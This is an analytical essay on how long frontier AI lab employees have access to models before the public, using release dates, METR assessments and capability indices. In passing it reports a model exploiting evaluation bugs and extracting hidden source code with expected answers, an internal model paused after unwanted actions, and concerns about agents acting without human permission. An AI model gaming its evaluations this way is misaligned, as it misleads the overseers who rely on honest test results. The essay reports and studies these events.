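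Ten months later OpenAI had a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, says the model's first major result, the disproof of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures, was announced about two months earlier. Some staff must have been using the model by then, so by 20 July they were at least two months ahead of the public.

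For most of the company the lead was probably shorter. OpenAI described the use as limited and monitored, paused it after the model took unwanted actions, and restored limited access "several weeks" before the July post. Even the permitted users therefore had less time with the model than the dates suggest. An OpenAI employee speaking about AI progress in June 2026 might have worked with the model for weeks, or might have known little more than a reader of the May announcement. OpenAI did not say in the post which product, if any, the model would become.

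The lead on GPT-6 Astra is easier to date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Staff were already working with Astra by then, and the rollout began on 3 September, so their access lead was at least 27 days. Evaluation results followed on 1 September, so for 25 days outsiders knew of OpenAI's concern but had few evaluation scores.

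OpenAI released even more of the output of its unreleased mathematics model. In September 2026 it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts that the model had written. Outsiders could then check the proofs without having the model. Only staff could see how many attempts had failed and what each success had cost, which forecasters need to know to judge whether a system can do research routinely. The model was still unreleased on 6 October, but the public record gives no date for its first internal use, so it shows only that the staff's lead was at least a few weeks.

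The record is even less complete for three other models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The planned date suggests that staff had a nearly finished model by September, and once OpenAI shelved it, their access lead had no set end. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and on 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access. Google's staff could therefore also have had models that the public lacked, but the length of their lead is unknown because there is no date for internal use.

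### METR's access to internal models

Almost all of these dates come from the companies or from leaks, but in early 2026 METR had a chance to compare internal and public models directly at four companies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the period from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what those models could do. METR also evaluated public models. It designed the assessment around companies rather than product launches so that it could repeat it at regular intervals.

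This exercise is close to the ideal design for measuring how far ahead staff are. An evaluator could run the same tests on each company's best internal and best public models on the same day, then publish the difference. METR was instead studying whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and its executive summary doesn't give the size of the gap in months or scores. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Participants could redact non-public information and leave the exercise without METR disclosing that they had left.

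A single measurement of the gap between staff and public access at Anthropic on either 16 or 24 February would have been a poor estimate of the typical gap. When METR's assessment period opened on 16 February, the best model available to most of Anthropic's staff may have been Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since 5 February. On 24 February, staff got Mythos Preview, which nobody outside the company could use for another six weeks.

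METR's second round covered only Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers.

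METR used the unreleased models to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than how far ahead of the public its staff were. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. METR said its estimate was higher because it included data from new, unreleased Anthropic models.

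An outsider using only the published estimate would have put the pace at 1.7 times the old rate instead of 1.9. The difference is well within METR's margin of error and cannot be converted into months. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the internal models matter more than the two figures suggest. On his reading, the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models rule that out. This is a fair point about the shape of the trend, because the newest models are the best evidence on whether a jump was a single event, and staff saw their scores first.

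METR's other, weaker comparison of internal and released models comes from informal polls. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

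METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and METR's correction came out 83 days later. Until then, staff with access to the internal evidence had a more accurate picture of Anthropic's pace than outsiders who had read everything it published. This gave those staff a lead of nearly three months on the trend itself, separate from their lead on any one model.

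Outsiders cannot check that conclusion properly and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

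### The range for released and held-back models

For the ordinary releases since GPT-5, evaluators' dates give minimum access leads of seven to 28 days, and the Astra disclosure gives a similar minimum of 27 days. The true leads were probably about one to four months. The lower end of that range is based on Opus 4.6 and on how easily evaluators' dates can miss several weeks of use, and the upper end is based on o3's 117 days. For these models, the information lead usually ended at launch, or a little earlier if the company previewed its scores.

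Staff have longer access leads on models that labs hold back, and those leads have no fixed end. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public had a model of its class. By early November, they had used Model 2 for at least 113 days, and it was still unreleased. The information leads were shorter and varied more. They were at most four days for the olympiad result, at least 30 for Model 2, 42 for Mythos Preview's scores, and possibly as many as 96 for Model 3.

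## What makes the lead longer or shorter

Before a company can release a model, it has to finish training it, test it, build safeguards, find enough chips to serve customers and get any approval it needs. Much of this work happens in parallel, so the slowest step determines the earliest release date. The company may then choose to wait longer. In simplified form:

access lead = max(training, testing, safeguards, chips, approval) + chosen wait

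Each term inside the brackets is the number of days from internal deployment until that step is complete. Suppose the remaining training takes 50 days, testing takes 30, safeguards take 60 and the other steps take less. The access lead is at least 60 days. Cutting testing to 10 days would not shorten the lead, but adding 40 days of testing would lengthen it by 10.

### Competition

A rival's release makes an unreleased model worth less, because customers will pay most for the best model they can get. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that holds back its best model for a few months could therefore lose its whole commercial lead.

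GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a release that competition brought forward. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Altman declared a "code red", moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Awesome Capital (2025), copying a report in The Verge, wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date to the 9th under pressure from competitors. OpenAI launched it on the 11th. aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* says some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model.

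Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the code red had set the date. She said the company had been building the model "for many months" (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before the code red. Both accounts could be true if competition affected only the final step. Since OpenAI had planned a December launch anyway, competition shortened the lead by 20 days at most.

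Competition can also shorten testing without shortening the lead. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, because OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Yet o3 came out 117 days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI was still changing the model during that time, so testing was evidently not the slowest step.

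### Testing and safeguards

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. None of the outside testers below had that long. The times come from the disclosures that miclchen collected.

| Model | Outside tester | Time spent testing | Approximate weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
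| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Eight days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days | 6 |

If Anthropic had given UK AISI 20 working days with Opus 4.6, and everything else had been ready, it would have released the model more than three weeks later. It could have avoided the delay by sending an earlier checkpoint, but UK AISI would then have tested something less like the final product.

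Rushed testing can leave outsiders knowing less on release day. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long. A shorter testing period can therefore reduce the access lead while part of the information lead continues after release.

Safeguards caused a more open-ended delay in November 2026. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, the hold covers some newer models and lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. If staff keep using those models, every week of the pause adds a week to their access lead.

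Anthropic announced two other delays at the same time, but neither lengthens the lead. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, so staff will also wait longer for that model. It also introduced a 14-day wait before researchers can use a new frontier model to make future models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. If the release date stays the same, this rule shortens those researchers' access lead by up to two weeks, but it hardly affects the information lead, because other staff can study the model in the meantime.

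Anthropic probably did delay pretraining, though the exact length of the delay is uncertain. In a filing of 26 October, it told prospective investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches later objected that no outsider had seen the original pretraining date, so nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay.

### Dangerous capabilities and government approval

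Holding back a model that can find and exploit software flaws gives selected defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly for this reason, despite commercial pressure to release it. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Governments can also delay access after a company is ready to sell a model. In June 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic take Fable 5 offline until it fixed a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. On the seventh day of the suspension, thezvi argued in *AI #173* that this was impossible, because the skill needed to write secure code cannot be separated from the skill needed to attack it. Fable had already been released, so the suspension did not change its original access lead, but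 the public lost access while staff may have kept it.

Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported on 26 June that administration officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and would approve access customer by customer. Under this system, a few customers can have the model while most outsiders wait, even if OpenAI has finished its own tests.

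Government rules could shorten or lengthen the lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed legislation includes risk assessments before a company uses a model internally and lets regulators block dangerous releases. The assessments would delay staff access, which could shorten the lead, while a blocked release would lengthen it by keeping the public waiting for a model that staff already had.

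### Scarce chips and distillation

A company that serves a model to millions of customers needs chips that it could otherwise use for research. It may give up a lot of research this way if the model can do research itself. One participant in the interview study by Field and colleagues suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries.

There is little evidence that chip shortages have lengthened a staff lead. The Verge reported in December 2025 that OpenAI often changes planned release dates, and it listed server capacity among the reasons, but it did not attribute any particular delay to capacity. A shortage could plausibly lengthen the lead by delaying a release, but the effect in days is unknown.

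Distillation gives companies another reason to hold models back. Once a model is on sale, rivals can train their own models on its answers, which may help them catch up. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns. The report doesn't show that any company actually delayed a release.

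The same article reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI had missed the November launch of GLM-5.5, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation. If those defences continue to work, US companies will have less to lose by selling their best models and could be more willing to release them.

### What researchers expected companies to do

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about what companies would do with models that could significantly accelerate AI research. They had invited 182 people, and found participants through papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

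They then gave Claude the anonymized transcripts one at a time and had it classify each person's position. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed or conditional answers. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, but for the broader claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use.

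The first author read the transcripts and grouped the reasons that participants gave. A participant could mention several, including reasons on both sides.

| Direction | Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | Preserve a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Keep internal | Save limited computing power for research | 10 |
| Keep internal | Stop capabilities from spreading | 6 |
| Deploy publicly | Financial pressure | 10 |
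| Deploy publicly | Government intervention | 7 |
| Deploy publicly | Business model and culture | 6 |
| Deploy publicly | Value of specialized uses outside the lab | 4 |
| Deploy publicly | Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

The study is better evidence of which reasons researchers find persuasive than of how likely companies are to withhold models. The sample was small and not random, and participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. Nobody checked whether a second reader would group the reasons the same way. The question was about models that can significantly accelerate AI research, so the answers may not apply to ordinary releases.

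The participants' expectation that government would work against secrecy looks doubtful after the events of June 2026. It appeared in seven transcripts, and one researcher at a frontier lab predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself. The administration instead restricted public access to Fable and GPT-5.6. Officials may still demand access for themselves, but that would not shorten the public's wait.

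### Whether leads will grow

The best argument for short leads is that AI companies need money. A startup founder in the interview study said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing. Withholding the best model makes both harder, especially if a competitor is selling one that is nearly as good. Redwood Research expected this pressure to shrink employees' information advantage in the near term, and doubted that OpenAI could still withhold a leading model for seven months under this pressure.

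But Redwood Research also expected the trend to reverse if a company used AI to speed up its own research and became confident that it was well ahead of its competitors. Such a company could delay a release without losing customers to a better product, and could use its chips to get further ahead. This is the strongest argument for longer leads, because it gives a reason why the competitive pressure that keeps them short today might disappear.

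The essay *Model access for third parties*, written in late June 2026, put more weight on government. It guessed that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, because officials would have a larger role in release decisions and move slowly, and because more capable models would need more vetting. It also gave roughly a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy.

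A reader objected that companies could not keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The author replied that companies could sell existing models to more customers, demonstrate newer ones privately to investors, and make money from AI in other ways. Holding back better models would work better for a company with a large lead than for one whose rival is about to release something stronger.

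The three-to-six-month guess is for the gap between the best internal model and the best public model. It includes internal models that companies never release, so it is not quite an estimate of the access lead. A lab could release each product after six weeks and still keep a much stronger model for research.

Events since June give some support to both sides. Companies have kept releasing new models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Astra counts as a new generation, the outcome the essay gave a 10% chance is already ruled out.

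Companies have also held back more models. Anthropic's Model 2 had been internal for at least 113 days by 5 November, a lead that fits the guess of three to six months if no public model had matched it by then. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. A lead of three to six months therefore seems reasonable for models that labs withhold, but it is probably too long for most models they have released so far.

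Anthropic's pause will test how much competition still shortens the lead. The company listed its shares in November and now has to satisfy stock market investors while Google keeps releasing models. If Anthropic maintains the pause after losing customers to Google, it would be good evidence that safety concerns can keep leads long even in a close race.

### The costs of waiting

Long leads may also make AI more dangerous. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the crucial point is when a company lets a model automate AI research, because a model with bad goals could pass them on to its successors. Delaying public release doesn't prevent that. During the delay, outsiders can't learn what the model can do, safety researchers can't use it in their work, and a small group gains more power over everyone else. When the company releases a model, society may face one large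 jump in capability instead of several smaller ones.

The essay accepts that delaying public release can reduce misuse in the short term, especially if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It says the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that rivals get a tool for their own AI research and answers they can distil. Delaying release might also make it politically easier to delay internal use later. The essay tentatively concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

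AI Futures Notes proposes that the public get models that are nearly able to automate AI research before the company uses them for that research, which would reverse the usual order. Amodei has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models to build their successors. If a company released a model to the public during that wait, its capability researchers would be the last to start using it.

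## How much capability fits into the lead

How much better a model can get in 60 or 90 days depends on how fast AI is improving. Forecasters often measure that speed with METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), either of which can convert a lead in months into a difference in ability.

### Time horizon

The time horizon is usually given for tasks that a model completes half the time, though METR also reports it at an 80% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid professionals to do the work as quickly as they can. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write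 as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a human needs for it, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the logistic curve through these two points has a slope b of 1, and the model should complete about 94% of one-hour tasks.

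METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, and the human testers start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire. Mythos Preview's horizon therefore doesn't show that it can do half of what an experienced employee does in two working days. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

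METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To estimate h precisely, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes nearly everything, a few lucky or unlucky runs can move h by many hours. Cheating also makes h hard to measure. METR (2026) started to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or broken the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

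*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new results METR published on 20 November as evidence about public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An employee with early access to a model that is much better at coding may therefore have learned little about whether it can choose a research direction.

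METR originally estimated that the frontier time horizon doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had inflated some recent horizons, so 89 days may be slightly too short. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Its author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Four months, the doubling time Newsroom America gives for METR's plot before the November update, is a reasonable central figure.

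### The Epoch Capabilities Index

On the ECI, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. The index covers more models than the time horizon does, and in August 2026 METR still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Epoch estimates the recent pace at 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's figure is 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

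A single ECI score is quite uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the usual pace. The difference between two models' scores is probably more reliable. For most recent models, the upper limit of the interval is seven or eight points above the score, which suggests that much of the error is shared and partly cancels out when models are compared.

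The two measures give fairly similar rates of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 to 15 ECI points a year would mean the horizon doubles every 4.0 to 4.3 months.

Neither measure has units of constant size. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI ability works this way. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours may be a smaller or larger improvement than going from eight to 16. We can say that a lead is three points or half a doubling, but not that three points matter as much at 160 as at 130.

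### Converting months into capability

If the horizon doubles every D days, then over a lead of L days it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(L/D)

ECI scores rise linearly instead, so we multiply the yearly gain in points by the lead in years. The table uses three leads: the 42 days between internal use of Mythos Preview and its limited release, 2.5 months for an ordinary release, and seven months for GPT-4.

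| Lead | Horizon growth, doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days | ECI points at 14–15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.6–1.7 |
| 2.5 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 2.9–3.1 |
| 7 months | 5.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.0 times | 8.2–8.8 |

Suppose the best public model has a horizon of 12 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. Staff with a 42-day lead would have a model with a horizon of about 15 hours. A lead of 2.5 months would raise that to 18 or 19 hours, and a lead of seven months to 40 hours, roughly a working week. The doubling time in the 207-day column is close to METR's original long-run estimate. At that pace, GPT-4's seven-month wait amounted to about one doubling, whereas the same wait now would amount to nearly two.

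These factors describe benchmark tasks. For real research work, the best public evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An employee seven months ahead of the public could therefore have seen the success rate on the shorter tasks double. If the gain was steady, a 42-day lead corresponded to a gain of four or five percentage points.

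We can also check the growth factor against OpenAI's figures. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they completed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That fits any entry in the table's bottom row except perhaps the lowest. OpenAI warned, though, that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate the gain if researchers handed over harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

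Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. This gap alone does not change the value of a lead, because if the real horizon is always a thirtieth of the benchmark horizon, both grow by the same factor. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the table overstates how much reliable research help staff gain, even if it is right about test scores.

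### Why the average misleads

The table treats progress as smooth, but staff get new models in steps. What they can see that outsiders can't depends on two particular models:

gap = best internal model − best public model

Anthropic's releases in early 2026 show how uneven the gains between models are. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5.4 points higher on Epoch's index. Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after that and scored only 0.9 points higher. At the usual pace, each gain would have been just under three points.

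Even 5.4 points overstates how much Anthropic's staff could learn about the frontier from Opus 4.6, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored only 1.1 points lower. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, customers could already use GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored about a point and a half higher. An employee who had used Opus 4.7 for two months before release had an access lead, but on this index the model was no better than what the public had.

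Mythos Preview was a much larger step. Until it arrived, staff and the public probably both had Opus 4.6 as their best model, so the gap was close to zero. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. That is at least a third longer, and the true difference could be much bigger because METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours.

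Anthropic's own version of the ECI gives a better idea of the size of the step. In its assessment of Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, which had risen by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. Steady progress at that pace would add only 1.6 points over a 42-day lead. An outsider who knew the exact length of the lead but assumed average progress would therefore have badly underestimated what staff had seen.

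Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the margin of error. Customers who judged Anthropic's progress by that April release would have seen an ordinary update, while some staff had been using Mythos Preview for seven weeks. But the public could already read Mythos Preview's scores, so the staff's information lead was much smaller than the difference between the two models.

Withheld models can also be only a small step ahead of public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used METR's November graph to compare Anthropic's Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 with public models with the same dates on the graph. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair came from the same pretrained model, but this is a guess.

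If dprkay's reading is right, the length of the access lead is a poor guide to the capability gap. A public model of about the same age was nearly as good as Model 2, although staff had Model 2 for at least 113 days without a public release. At 29 points a year, that lead would be worth nine points. By October the better comparison was between the latest public Claude and Model 4, which scored higher than Anthropic's earlier internal models.

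The same difference in score can also correspond to different amounts of time. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The average gap in score was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### When progress speeds up

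If the pace of progress doubles, the doubling time halves. Staff with the same lead then see twice as many doublings, or twice as many ECI points, and the growth factor over the lead is squared. A 2.5-month lead is worth a factor of 1.5 with a four-month doubling time and 2.4 with a two-month doubling time.

If progress keeps accelerating, a fixed delay means a larger gap in capability every year. *Model access for third parties* makes this argument with estimates of how much AI speeds up software research, taken from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The essay compares people who have the newest AI with people whose AI is three or six months old.

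In the model, AI is automating coding in June 2028, and insiders do software research 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI. Outsiders work about twice as fast with AI models that are three months old and about 1.5 times as fast with ones that are six months old, though the author put question marks beside both figures. By February 2029, when AI can do all digital tasks, insiders work 84 times as fast, compared with nine times for outsiders three months behind and 3.3 times for those six months behind. In May 2029, with superintelligence, insiders work 1,700 times as fast, compared with 84 times at a three-month lag and nine times at a six-month lag.

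With a three-month lag, insiders are therefore 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, nine times as fast in February 2029 and 20 times as fast in May 2029. With a six-month lag, they are nearly 190 times as fast in May 2029.

These numbers come from a forecasting model, not measurements. The figures for later dates all lie on one steep curve. The 84-fold speed-up that insiders have in February reaches outsiders three months later, so the huge advantages follow directly from the assumption that research speeds up 20-fold in a single spring. The author also expected the table to overstate the gap, because many outsiders will do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research. The dates are also outdated. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* recounts that the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic.

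The measured acceleration is much smaller. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put Anthropic's pace at about twice the old rate, but thezvi quotes METR as writing that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

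If that share applies to METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, already more than the 1.5 that the essay's table implies for the end of 2027. The comparison is rough, because METR measured improvement in models and the table gives the speed of software research. Still, it suggests that the AI Futures model was too slow at the start of its curve. Nobody has evidence yet about the later part of the curve, where the speed-up reaches 84 or 1,700.

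It is also unclear how far the doubling extends beyond Anthropic, and there is no good evidence yet of a sustained doubling across the industry. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's 14, and the two figures cover different periods.

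Anthropic's doubling may partly reflect an unusually slow period before it. Infobae reports that METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been abnormally low, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's finding on training compute, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

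Anthropic's index may also measure something different from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on high scores in Epoch's. He would give more weight to Anthropic's index because he thinks coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research. If he is right, the acceleration that staff can see in that index may be a better early sign of faster research than the steadier industry average.

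For now, estimates of what an ordinary lead is worth vary by a factor of about two because the acceleration is uncertain. The figures here assume that the horizon doubled every four months before the acceleration and that its growth then sped up as much as the index's did. On those assumptions, a 2.5-month lead would multiply the horizon by 1.6 at the bottom of METR's range, 1.8 with other companies' models included, 2.3 at METR's main estimate and 3.5 at the top of the range.

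## How much of the lead reaches employees, and how much gets out

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, also puts the insiders' advantage at about 2.5 months, but its figure covers much more than early access to a model. In spring 2026 it asked how much an outside researcher would learn by taking a job at a frontier company. The author compared joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and learning whatever private information comes with the job, with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He judged both by how much they would help him make AI go well, and estimated that they would be equally useful if n were about 2.5.

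The crystal ball shows semi-public information about the whole industry, including rumours, while the job gives private information about one company. The figure therefore doesn't measure how early employees see any model. An employee might see the company's own models four months early and still gain only 2.5 months' worth of knowledge, because they wouldn't know rivals' plans. But much of what employees know never becomes public, which raises the figure even if they see no model early.

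### How the author reached 2.5 months

He thought the most valuable knowledge employees have is about safety practice, including how their company trains current models to behave well, which problems turn up, and how it prevents misuse. His main example was character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do it, or how they combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Employees can also judge how their managers would react to signs that a model was misaligned. Inside information had moderately changed some employees' views on the risk of misalignment, while others told him it had made little difference.

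He ranked knowledge of model capabilities second. He gave GPT-4 and o1 as examples of long leads, but thought staff now learn about capabilities not much sooner than outsiders, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. That was a fair description of most released models, but it is less accurate for the ones companies held back, and he wrote before Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August and Models 3 and 4 in November. He also said that only one month passed between the internal deployment of Mythos Preview and the publication of its evaluation results, but it was six weeks.

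Algorithms came last, because he doubted that companies have many important secrets. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, and he could not think of a publicly known change in model architecture since GPT-1 that mattered for understanding alignment. But he named three discoveries that some insiders had early. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. He thought OpenAI's staff also had a big lead in learning that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. The third discovery was training models to reason at length, which OpenAI kept quiet about, apparently in the mistaken belief that its rivals already knew.

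The estimate is one researcher's judgement. The median estimate among company staff he asked was similar, but he did not say how many he asked and would have liked a proper survey. He is also unusually well connected, so an ordinary outsider would probably gain more than 2.5 months from the same job.

The figure could easily be too high for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. The author was measuring usefulness for safety work, and knowing the details of character training helps little in predicting timelines. The three early discoveries matter more to a forecaster than to most safety researchers, and he wrote that the Chinchilla laws in particular would have helped predict AI progress. But he suspected that companies now have fewer such secrets.

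### Replies to the estimate

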